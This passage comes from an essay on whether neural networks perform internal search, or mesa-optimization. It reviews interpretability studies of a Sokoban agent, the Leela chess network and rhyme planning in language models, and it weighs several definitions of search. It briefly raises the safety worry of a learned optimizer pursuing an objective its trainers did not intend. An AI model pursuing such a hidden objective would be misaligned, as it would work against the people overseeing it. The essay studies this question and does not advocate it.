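| longer push, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for random vectors varied so much that at least one set must have succeeded in most of the walking levels. Disturbing the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The third layer's results for pushing are harder to explain this way, because random vectors almost never worked there. The researchers also supplied only the first arrow of the long route, so the agent had to fill in most of it itself.

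### Evidence that the agent evaluates its plans

The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Bush and colleagues call it qualitative, and it consists mainly of pictures of decoded plans changing from tick to tick in levels they designed for the purpose. In one level, the first decoded plan is to push a box down a corridor and then sideways to the nearest target. This can't work, because the agent would be stuck behind the box and couldn't reach the side it has to push from next. Within a few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that works.

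The pictures don't establish that the agent considered the short route and rejected it, because they don't show a score for either route or a part of the network that assigns one. A network that makes a crude first guess and improves it in later layers could produce the same pictures without comparing the two routes.

The researchers also measured whether the decoded plans improved over time. They made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the plans' macro F1 rose over those ticks. This score measures how well the plans match what the agent later did, which is a reasonable proxy for their quality in a network that usually solves its levels.

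They then compared versions of the network saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read best also solved the most additional levels, out of 1,000, when given five steps to think. An argmax classifier can't benefit from extra time.

So the agent builds candidates that nobody fixed in advance and improves them iteratively. The number of candidates is harder to determine. The arrows can form an enormous number of patterns, but so can the outputs of a row of independent classifiers. The connected paths are better evidence, because an arrow on one square is useful only if it fits the arrows next to it. The experiments don't identify an evaluator separate from the process that builds the plans.

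### How one route suppresses another

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further by examining the weights of a network of the same type. They found that 59 of the 96 numbers the network keeps for each square hold parts of a plan. One of them, for example, is high on squares from which the agent will push a box to the right, and it can be read without a probe.

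They tested this sorting by erasing what the network remembered from the previous step. Erasing the 59 plan numbers reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the plan numbers still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of plan numbers doesn't fully explain the difference.

The weights also show how the network builds a route. It first marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. At each stage of the computation, it extends these marks by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Walls produce negative values, which the same weights that extend a route also carry back along it. This erases a dead end and allows another route to grow.

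To test this kind of backtracking, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for moments when part of a plan faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. The fading stopped in 85.1% of cases for the numbers that store distant moves and in 48.9% for those that store imminent ones. The researchers think the second figure is lower partly because negative values have other uses in the numbers that store imminent moves.

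Sometimes two routes leave a box in different directions. In one level, the box could go down and then right, or right and then down, and both routes were visible at the first tick. The directions inhibit each other, so the slightly stronger route soon suppressed the weaker one. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is direct evidence of a rejected alternative and of the mechanism behind the rejection.

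Taufeeque and colleagues describe that mechanism as approximating an argmax, so the operation at the centre of the triviality objection also appears deeper in the network. Unlike a classifier's argmax, this one selects among routes that the network has just built. The network also learned this mechanism, about 19 million steps into a training run of 2 billion, whereas the argmax at the end of an image classifier is not learned.

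It is less clear that the network evaluates whole routes. The researchers placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer one, although training slightly penalised every step. When the long route needed three more squares and the short one two, it chose the short one. It seems to favour whichever route connects first with a strong signal. This usually produces short routes without any part of the network measuring their length.

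Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless compare the strengths of the routes to action values and conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Their case is much stronger than one based on an output layer. They list four components of a search algorithm: a representation of states, a model of which states can follow which, a rule for what to explore next, and a value function for the final choice. An image classifier lacks at least the second. But someone who thinks search requires an evaluator that scores finished candidates could still object that this network builds and prunes routes without one. The researchers also admit that small changes, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change the chosen plan for no apparent reason.

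In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) checked the first Sokoban study by giving teams of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and the original research question, but no web access. The teams recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 main findings. They were better at finding representations of future moves than at explaining how plans form or changing those plans, and they missed the network's bidirectional search. This is only modest support for the first study, since Chung worked on both and the earlier paper may have been in the AI models' training data.

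### Future moves in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the tree search. The network computes one logit for each possible move, so its output has the same form as a classifier's. It also has a separate list of numbers for each square, which let the researchers look for information about future moves in the lists for the squares where pieces would land.

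The experiment used 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version of it doesn't. Each puzzle has one best line of play, in which the network plays the first and third moves and its opponent plays the second.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that mattered greatly to the strong network and little to the weak one. They then copied the numbers for a single square from the run on the altered board into the run on the original. Replacing the numbers for the square where the *third* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average in one of the later layers, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing those for the most influential of 61 other squares reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

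The network evidently uses information about a move that it can't make until its next turn. In 92% of puzzles, a probe also correctly predicted the square where that move would land, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

The researchers also tested whether the network considers the consequences of a later move. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, pass information between squares following the way a particular piece moves. When the third move was a rook move, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on information from the square where the rook landed. In 60% of the puzzles tested, this reduced the log odds of the network's preferred first move by at least 1.5. The network therefore seems to work out what the rook would do from its new square, much as the requirement of predicted outcomes demands.

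All this evidence concerns the line of play that won. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they think one might call search. Alternatives were hard to see in their puzzles, because they chose only puzzles with a single best line that the network had found. They also didn't show that the network iterates, and its 15 layers would limit any iteration.

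### Looking for the lines that lost

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied the same network and found faint traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh. He also collected 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave the first move of each a probability of about one half. Interfering with the first move of one line made the other line more likely.

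That result alone would not distinguish the network from an image classifier, because softmax alone raises the probability of every other option when one option's logit falls. In the small classifier, lowering the dog logit from 1 to 0 raises the probability of "cat" from 0.665 to 0.787, although the cat logit stays at 2.

Interfering with the third move of one line often made the first move of the other more likely, so the network had apparently looked ahead along both lines, including the one that lost support. One of the attention heads involved seemed to treat the two lines independently. This would fit a system that works out the consequences of several moves in parallel and compares them in the output layer, roughly as TreeQN does. The ordinary argmax at the end may then be the final step of a real search, though Cruz says he can't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

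Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the calculations behind competing moves in a newer version of Leela. In one position, the queen could deliver checkmate at once. The network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8%, the checkmate 28.8%, and a third move 26.1%. The researchers switched off internal features one at a time, recorded how much a move's probability changed, and linked the important features into a pathway for that move. The pathway for the checkmate included features for the bishop supporting the queen and for an enemy rook defending nearby squares.

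The pathways for different moves were highly parallel, but separate pathways to separate scores are not enough to show that a network searches. The method starts from a move that the researchers choose and works back from its score. We could do the same for "fox" in an image classifier and find the features that raise or lower its logit. The chess content of the pathways is better evidence, because it shows that the network takes account of the opponent's defences. However, a network could assess those defences without working out the positions that would follow.

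*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a different sort of rejected alternative. The paper uses the logit lens to find which move each of Leela's layers ranked highest. The winning move was often ranked first in the middle layers, but the network's final output was a different move. The paper collects 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles. In 87.3% of them, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

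The earlier evidence of look-ahead was present in these puzzles too. A probe found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers had learned a general preference for safe play. When they adjusted the network's internal numbers to weaken its response to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On an ordinary set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had failed before and failed 129 that it had solved, so the preference for safety helps on some puzzles.

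Leela has a second output that estimates who will win from a given position. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the network chose. A program that tried both moves and compared those ratings would usually have chosen correctly, but the network doesn't apply this output to each possible move before choosing.

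This weakens the link between search and behaviour that made search interesting. Even if we know that a network looks ahead and which move its look-ahead supports, we can't be sure it will play that move.

### Rhymes that come before the line

A language model picks each token from the same fixed vocabulary. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does more than that when it writes rhyming couplets. In an example from Anthropic, which makes Claude, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and the second ends with "starving rabbit". The second line has to make sense as well as rhyme. The researchers expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

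In one paper's experiment on a model writing rhymed lines, features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A blog review of the paper names "rabbit" and "habit" as two of the words. Suppressing the features for one word and adding those for another changed how the line ended. The same intervention had no effect at other positions in the text.

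At the line break, the model already represents "rabbit", a word it will need several tokens later. The output layer alone can't explain this, because the next token is the first word of the line. The model also represents more than one candidate, so we can see an alternative that lost. But the candidates are few, and they are single words already in the model's vocabulary, much like the foods that come to mind when someone is choosing dinner. Representing two words also doesn't show that the model tried out a line for each and compared the results. It may just have a stronger association with one of them, and nothing in the experiment requires repeated rounds.

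*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* proposes a stricter test, under which a model plans only if a single representation helps cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For instance, if a model is going to write "accountant", the representation of that word should also make it write "an" instead of "a". Some models passed in simple cases like this, and removing the relevant features changed their output. With couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

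Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested three families of models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, in more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and it worked better in larger models. They then replaced internal numbers to test whether the models used this information, and found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on it. A successful probe therefore doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe reads. *What's the plan?* reports a more positive result, that steering could change the rhymes of many models. Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal numbers.

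These two findings may be compatible. Steering shows that a model will respond to a strong signal about a rhyme when researchers supply one. Replacing the model's own internal values tests whether it relies on such a signal without steering, so this second test is more relevant to a claim about what the model normally does.

Ma and Rui's mostly negative result also shows that their causal test distinguishes between language models. All language models meet the generate-and-evaluate definition, so it can't distinguish between them.

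## Combining requirements, or treating search as a matter of degree

Each of the four requirements has problems on its own, but a combination might do better. The table applies one version of each requirement to systems from the earlier sections. "Many" means more than 1,000 candidates, an arbitrary threshold. "Builds" is the stricter construction requirement, which requires a system to assemble candidates in several steps and compare some that differ in more than the last step. "Outcomes" means the system works out what each candidate would lead to and scores that. "Feedback" means earlier scores affect which candidates the system scores next.

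| System | Candidates | Many | Builds | Outcomes | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| softmax classifier | cat, dog, fox | no | no | no | no |
| next-token choice | tokens | yes | no | no | no |
| DQN | actions | no | no | no | no |
| TreeQN, two steps | sequences of actions | no | yes | yes | no |
| region-proposal detector | boxes | yes | no | no | yes |
| greedy decoding | texts | yes | no | no | yes |
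| classifier that optimizes for each digit | digits | no | no | no | no |
| exhaustive enumeration | sequences of three cube turns | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Sokoban agent | routes | unclear | yes | unclear | probably |

Some of these entries are debatable. The detector gets a "yes" for feedback only because its first scores determine which 300 boxes the second part scores. The digit classifier gets four "no" entries because all its feedback is inside the evaluator, and because the seven it draws is an explanation of the picture, not a result of answering "seven". If we counted each candidate as a digit plus a list of numbers, three of the four would change to "yes".

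Any one of the requirements in the last three columns is enough to exclude the softmax classifier, next-token choice and the DQN, so adding a second doesn't help and can only exclude more genuine searches. Requiring both construction and outcomes keeps TreeQN and exhaustive enumeration, but excludes the Viterbi algorithm, which predicts no outcomes, and the wedding guest, who built neither plan. Requiring feedback as well excludes TreeQN and enumeration too, leaving at most the Sokoban agent.

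Requiring construction *or* outcomes works much better. It includes the Viterbi algorithm, the wedding guest, beam search and the program that looks one cube turn ahead, and it still excludes the detector, greedy decoding and every plain classifier. It also excludes gradient descent, which never compares two candidates. Adding feedback as a third alternative would include gradient descent, but it would also include the detector and greedy decoding.

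The "or" version is weak because it looks like a list of things we already wanted to call search. Tagging words and imagining a train journey don't obviously share anything that would help predict what a network will do. If we care about goals, the requirement of predicted outcomes is the more useful of the two, and we could ask only about that.

No combination of the four requirements using "and", "or" and "not" can separate the person who tries ten keys and keeps the smoothest from the cat, dog and fox classifier, because both fail all four. Each has few candidates, builds none of them, predicts nothing and uses no feedback. We could widen the third requirement to include observing outcomes by trying things out, which would let in the keys but not the classifier. This makes little difference to internal search, though, because a network can't try its options in the world halfway through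 a forward pass.

### How much search, and what kind

Someone could instead drop the sharp line, accept that classifiers search a little, and ask how much a given system searches. Demski's account already suggests this, since it covers a range from evaluations that use few resources to ones that use many. A graded measure can still distinguish between networks even if all of them search to some degree, just as height helps predict who plays professional basketball even though everyone has a height.

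The hard part of treating search as a matter of degree is finding something to measure. Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) defines search as a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best, and calls a process more "search-like" the more candidates it considers. (Vendrov's main argument was that gradient descent seldom produces such processes, because they take up computation and memory that a network could use for better rules of thumb.) His central examples are A* and gradient descent, which typically evaluate millions of candidates on realistic problems. A person solving a problem may evaluate only a few dozen directly, which he describes as not very search-like.

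By this count, an ImageNet classifier is more search-like than a person, and a classifier with 8.6 million labels is in the same range as A*. Vendrov presumably didn't intend this, since in the comments he put programs that map inputs directly to actions at the opposite end of the scale. A classifier seems to fit that description too, so the same classifier falls near both ends.

Perhaps we should measure how much search contributes to a model's output. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this in a comment on John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He pointed out that a model can't compare $10^{100}$ plans, but it might compare ten or a million and pick the best. The result would then depend mostly on which plans it generated.

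We can roughly quantify this with Yudkowsky's measure. Finding the best of $10^{100}$ plans takes about 332 bits of optimization, and choosing the best of a million random plans supplies about 20. If the model chooses from a million plans and ends up with the best of all $10^{100}$, the other 312 bits must come from whatever proposed the million, and search supplied about 6% of the optimization.

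Unfortunately, a classifier counts as 100% search by this standard. A fixed list of 1,000 labels doesn't help find the right one for a particular picture, so choosing by score supplies all 10 bits.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the winter 2022 cohort of a research training programme, moves from the amount of search to the kind. It grants that the 2019 definition may cover some very ordinary things. One could argue, it says, that sparse linear regression (a statistical method that fits data using few variables) searches according to an objective function, and so does a transformer's attention layer, which scans many inputs and reweights them. The post finds this an unhelpful way to think about transformers but admits that "it might technically fulfill the criterion". It doesn't mention image classifiers, though the same concession would seem to apply.

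They conclude that it isn't meaningful to ask whether transformers "truly" do mesa-optimization. They prefer to ask whether a model can do the kind that could cause serious harm, which they think depends mainly on long-term planning. A language model that reasons step by step in a long text is near the bottom of their scale. One that can also write plans to some form of memory and use them later is in the middle. An AI at the top simulates large parts of the world, such as how a large number of people would react to a political event, and then carries out whichever plan scores best in simulation.

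They also expect the change from one end to the other to be gradual. They compare current networks to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time for a tree search and relies on habits shaped by years of slower searching. The networks, they suggest, similarly use a messy stack of heuristics that approximates parts of a search. On this view, GPT-2 does a bit of mesa-optimization, GPT-3 does a bit more, and GPT-4 does more again.

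Some of this is testable. They predict that a network trained on small knapsack problems, where the task is to choose the most valuable items that fit a weight limit, won't rediscover the standard algorithms. One commenter expected the opposite if the network had more layers than the largest weight, and the person who replied said that such a result would change their view "quite a bit". They make the same prediction for networks that solve mazes. They had also said that their arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence. The Sokoban network that extends its routes a square or so at a time reuses its layers, so it isn't clear evidence against them, even though it applies the same learned step again and again.

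They change the subject when they move to harm. Their scale measures planning, and the cat, dog and fox classifier is off that scale altogether, rather than at its low end. They also don't explain how to tell that GPT-3 does more mesa-optimization than GPT-2. They hope that researchers might derive scaling laws for it, formulas for how it grows with model size, but nobody can fit a formula to a quantity they can't measure. One commenter was only somewhat interested in how much mesa-optimization is happening, and cared more about what kinds of cognitive work a model does and towards what ends. Those are good questions, and we can ask them without using the word "search".

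### Search as general problem-solving

*What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) keeps the word "search" but gives it a different meaning, defining a general-purpose search process by its inputs and outputs. Such a process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

He wrote the post because many readers seemed to picture search as "babble and prune", producing whole solutions and throwing out the bad ones, which is close to the generate-and-evaluate definition. He thinks people mostly plan differently. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries starts by looking for a free hour, because free hours are harder to find than shops. Then they pick a shop near wherever they will be, and perhaps move the trip to the end of the day so the frozen food can go straight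 home. They have ruled out a huge number of plans without imagining one from start to finish. Even A*, looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, finds routes to places in between, such as Sacramento, rather than comparing many complete routes.

A reader, Leon Lang, suspected that babbling still happened at a lower level, since a program that shows which shops are open has to go through a database to find them. Wentworth answered that babbling is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the algorithmic work goes into breaking a big problem into small ones. On this view, scoring every item on a short list can be a step in a search without being a search itself. That would also explain why an argmax comes at the end of so many different systems.

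The definition seems to exclude the small classifier. It takes in a picture, not a goal, and nobody can ask it for the animal most likely to scratch the sofa. (We could call every picture a new problem, of course, and then it solves a great many. The definition only helps if the goal itself has to be one of the inputs.)

Wentworth had already defended this idea in the comments on Vendrov's post, where two objections came up. Vendrov said the definition seemed to describe any optimization process, including Gauss-Jordan elimination. Given $x + y = 5$ and $x - y = 1$, Gauss-Jordan elimination can subtract the second equation from the first to get $2y = 4$, so $y = 2$ and $x = 3$. It evaluates no possibilities, and Vendrov thought it would be strange to call it a search. He sees search as a fuzzy subset of optimization, whereas Wentworth uses the two words almost interchangeably.

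Another commenter found the definition "far too broad", since it seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems. This is the triviality objection applied to a different definition. Wentworth replied that his definition excludes methods specific to a small number of problems, because search is about *general* problem-solving. He added that AI researchers have historically used the word this way, and that this sense is the one relevant to mesa-optimization.

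The reply deals with lookup tables fairly well. A map with 3,000 roads, any of which may be closed, has $2^{3000}$ possible combinations of closures. No table could hold a route for each, but A* needs only the current map. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* turns this into a test. If a program gives more correct answers than a table of its length could store, it must be doing something other than looking them up. But passing this test doesn't show that a program searches. An ordinary image classifier would probably pass it too, because it labels far more pictures than its weights could list.

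Gauss-Jordan elimination is a harder case because it solves linear equations of any size, and it is unclear whether that is a "fairly broad" range of problems. Oliver Sourbut, whose own scheme of proposing and promoting options includes a rock as a degenerate case, similarly complained that Wentworth's definition seems to include matrix inversion, a one-step way of fitting a line to data. Sourbut would call that a powerful heuristic and keep "search" for algorithms that weigh proposals. This brings back the criterion of evaluating candidates, and with it the question of whether the classifier counts.

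One set of course notes suggests that the historical claim is only partly right. UT Austin's *Search* describes search programs as "trying different sequences of actions" until they find a solution, which is closer to babble and prune. But the advantage it cites for search is the generality Wentworth describes. A programmer who doesn't know how to play chess well can code the rules and let the search find good moves.

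### Swapping the objective

If a search takes its goal as an input, we should be able to change the goal and keep everything else the same. Wentworth calls such a process retargetable. For example, a path-finding program that can find a route to Seattle can also find one to Portland if the user just types a different name.

A dispute about transformers shows why this might answer the triviality objection. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives weights with which a simplified attention layer performs one step of gradient descent on a regression problem. In the comments on a forum post about the result, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, davidad took it as strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought it vacuous to call the layer an optimizer, arguing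 that unless an optimizer has to be able to adapt to a new objective, "you can always take any program and say it's 'optimizing' some function". Such a function, like the imaginary scores we gave the thermostat, is highest when the program does what it does anyway.

Suppose the task is to find $w$ so that $wx$ is close to $y$, with $x = 2$ and $y = 6$, starting from $w = 1$ with a learning rate of 0.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the slope is $(wx - y)x = -8$, and one step takes $w$ to 1.8. If the loss is the absolute error, the slope is −2, and one step takes $w$ to 1.2. A general gradient descent program can take either loss as input and compute the matching step. A layer with the first rule built into its weights gives 1.8 even when the goal is to minimise the absolute error.

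The classifier is retargetable if we count its output weights as its objective. We can replace the six output weights while keeping the argmax and the layers that compute $h$, as engineers often do to reuse a trained image network for new classes. Suppose the new classes are day, dusk and night, with weights (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). For $h = (2, 1)$, the logits are 1, 3 and −2, so the answer is "dusk". The classifier selects by the new scores as reliably as it did by the old ones.

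That seems too easy, because somebody had to find out what dusk looks like and put it into the weights. The route planner needs only the name of a town and finds the route itself. Picking one of 1,000 towns takes about 10 bits, while adding a class to a network with 512 features takes 512 weights, or 8,192 bits at 16 bits per weight. A better test would be whether we can state the new objective without also supplying the means of achieving it. The classifier fails that test, and so does a DQN, because its action values all depend on the old scoring rules.

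CLIP still passes. Given a library of pictures and the words "A photo of a badger", it will pick out the most badger-like one, even if the user knows nothing about badgers. Most people would call this an image search, so it isn't absurd that CLIP passes. But internally CLIP still takes an argmax over a list of scores, and its objectives are about what a picture shows. Wentworth's definition excludes it only because a picture isn't a plan.

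Systems that do plan can pass to different degrees. In the submarine example, TreeQN's prediction of the next state doesn't depend on points, so we can keep it when the rules change. We have to drop the learned value of a state, because it estimates future points under the old rules. The two-step tree then counts only the points it predicts. Under the old rules, diving is worth 4 and surfacing 2, so the submarine dives. Suppose the rules change so that surfacing earns $2x$ points and diving earns nothing. From the state (2, 1), diving is now worth 0 and surfacing is worth 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6, so the submarine surfaces. We changed the function that predicts points and kept the one that predicts the next state, but we lost the stored estimates that accounted for points beyond two steps.

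The loss can be serious in practice. In the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, one reader considered retargeting the chess engine Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has. The search would carry over, but Stockfish's specialised rules for judging whether a move is winning and its endgame tables would not help. The reader expected the best algorithms for a given amount of computation to be specialised in this way. If so, requiring retargetability would count against the algorithms that search most efficiently.

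Wentworth thinks that useful shortcuts tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a decent guide for road trips wherever the driver is going. A program can discover that shortcut by ignoring the walls of a maze, solving the easier problem and using the answer as a rough estimate for the original. People are his main evidence that general methods work. He describes Benito, whose job over a couple of years included building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad. Shah asked whether we could easily retarget an adult's search if we could read and edit the brain, and said he expected not. Wentworth answered "basically 'yes'".

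A participant in the discussion of attention layers asked how much of a system we can change before we have built a new one instead of retargeting the old one, and suspected that there might be no clear cutoff. For example, replacing a classifier's last layer changes very little of a deep network but every weight in the tiny one.

Even a clear version of the test might miss what Hubinger and colleagues feared. The agent that learned to go to red things would be a problem because of its objective, whether or not anyone could give it another. Gradient descent might well build that objective into every shortcut the agent uses. Shah made a related point about systems that call a general search routine with one subgoal after another. He wouldn't call them mesa-optimizers because he couldn't see what their objective would be.

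Wentworth hoped to use retargetability for safety. If researchers could find a network's search process and its own concept of, say, what its user wants, they could point the search at that concept, and it would no longer matter which objective training had produced. He admitted that a trained network may contain no retargetable search, but suggested that such a network might not be very dangerous. Stockfish is some reason to doubt this, since it is far stronger than any human player and much of that strength is useless for anything except winning at chess. One commenter answered that such specialised systems won't be the general ones that pose most of the risk.
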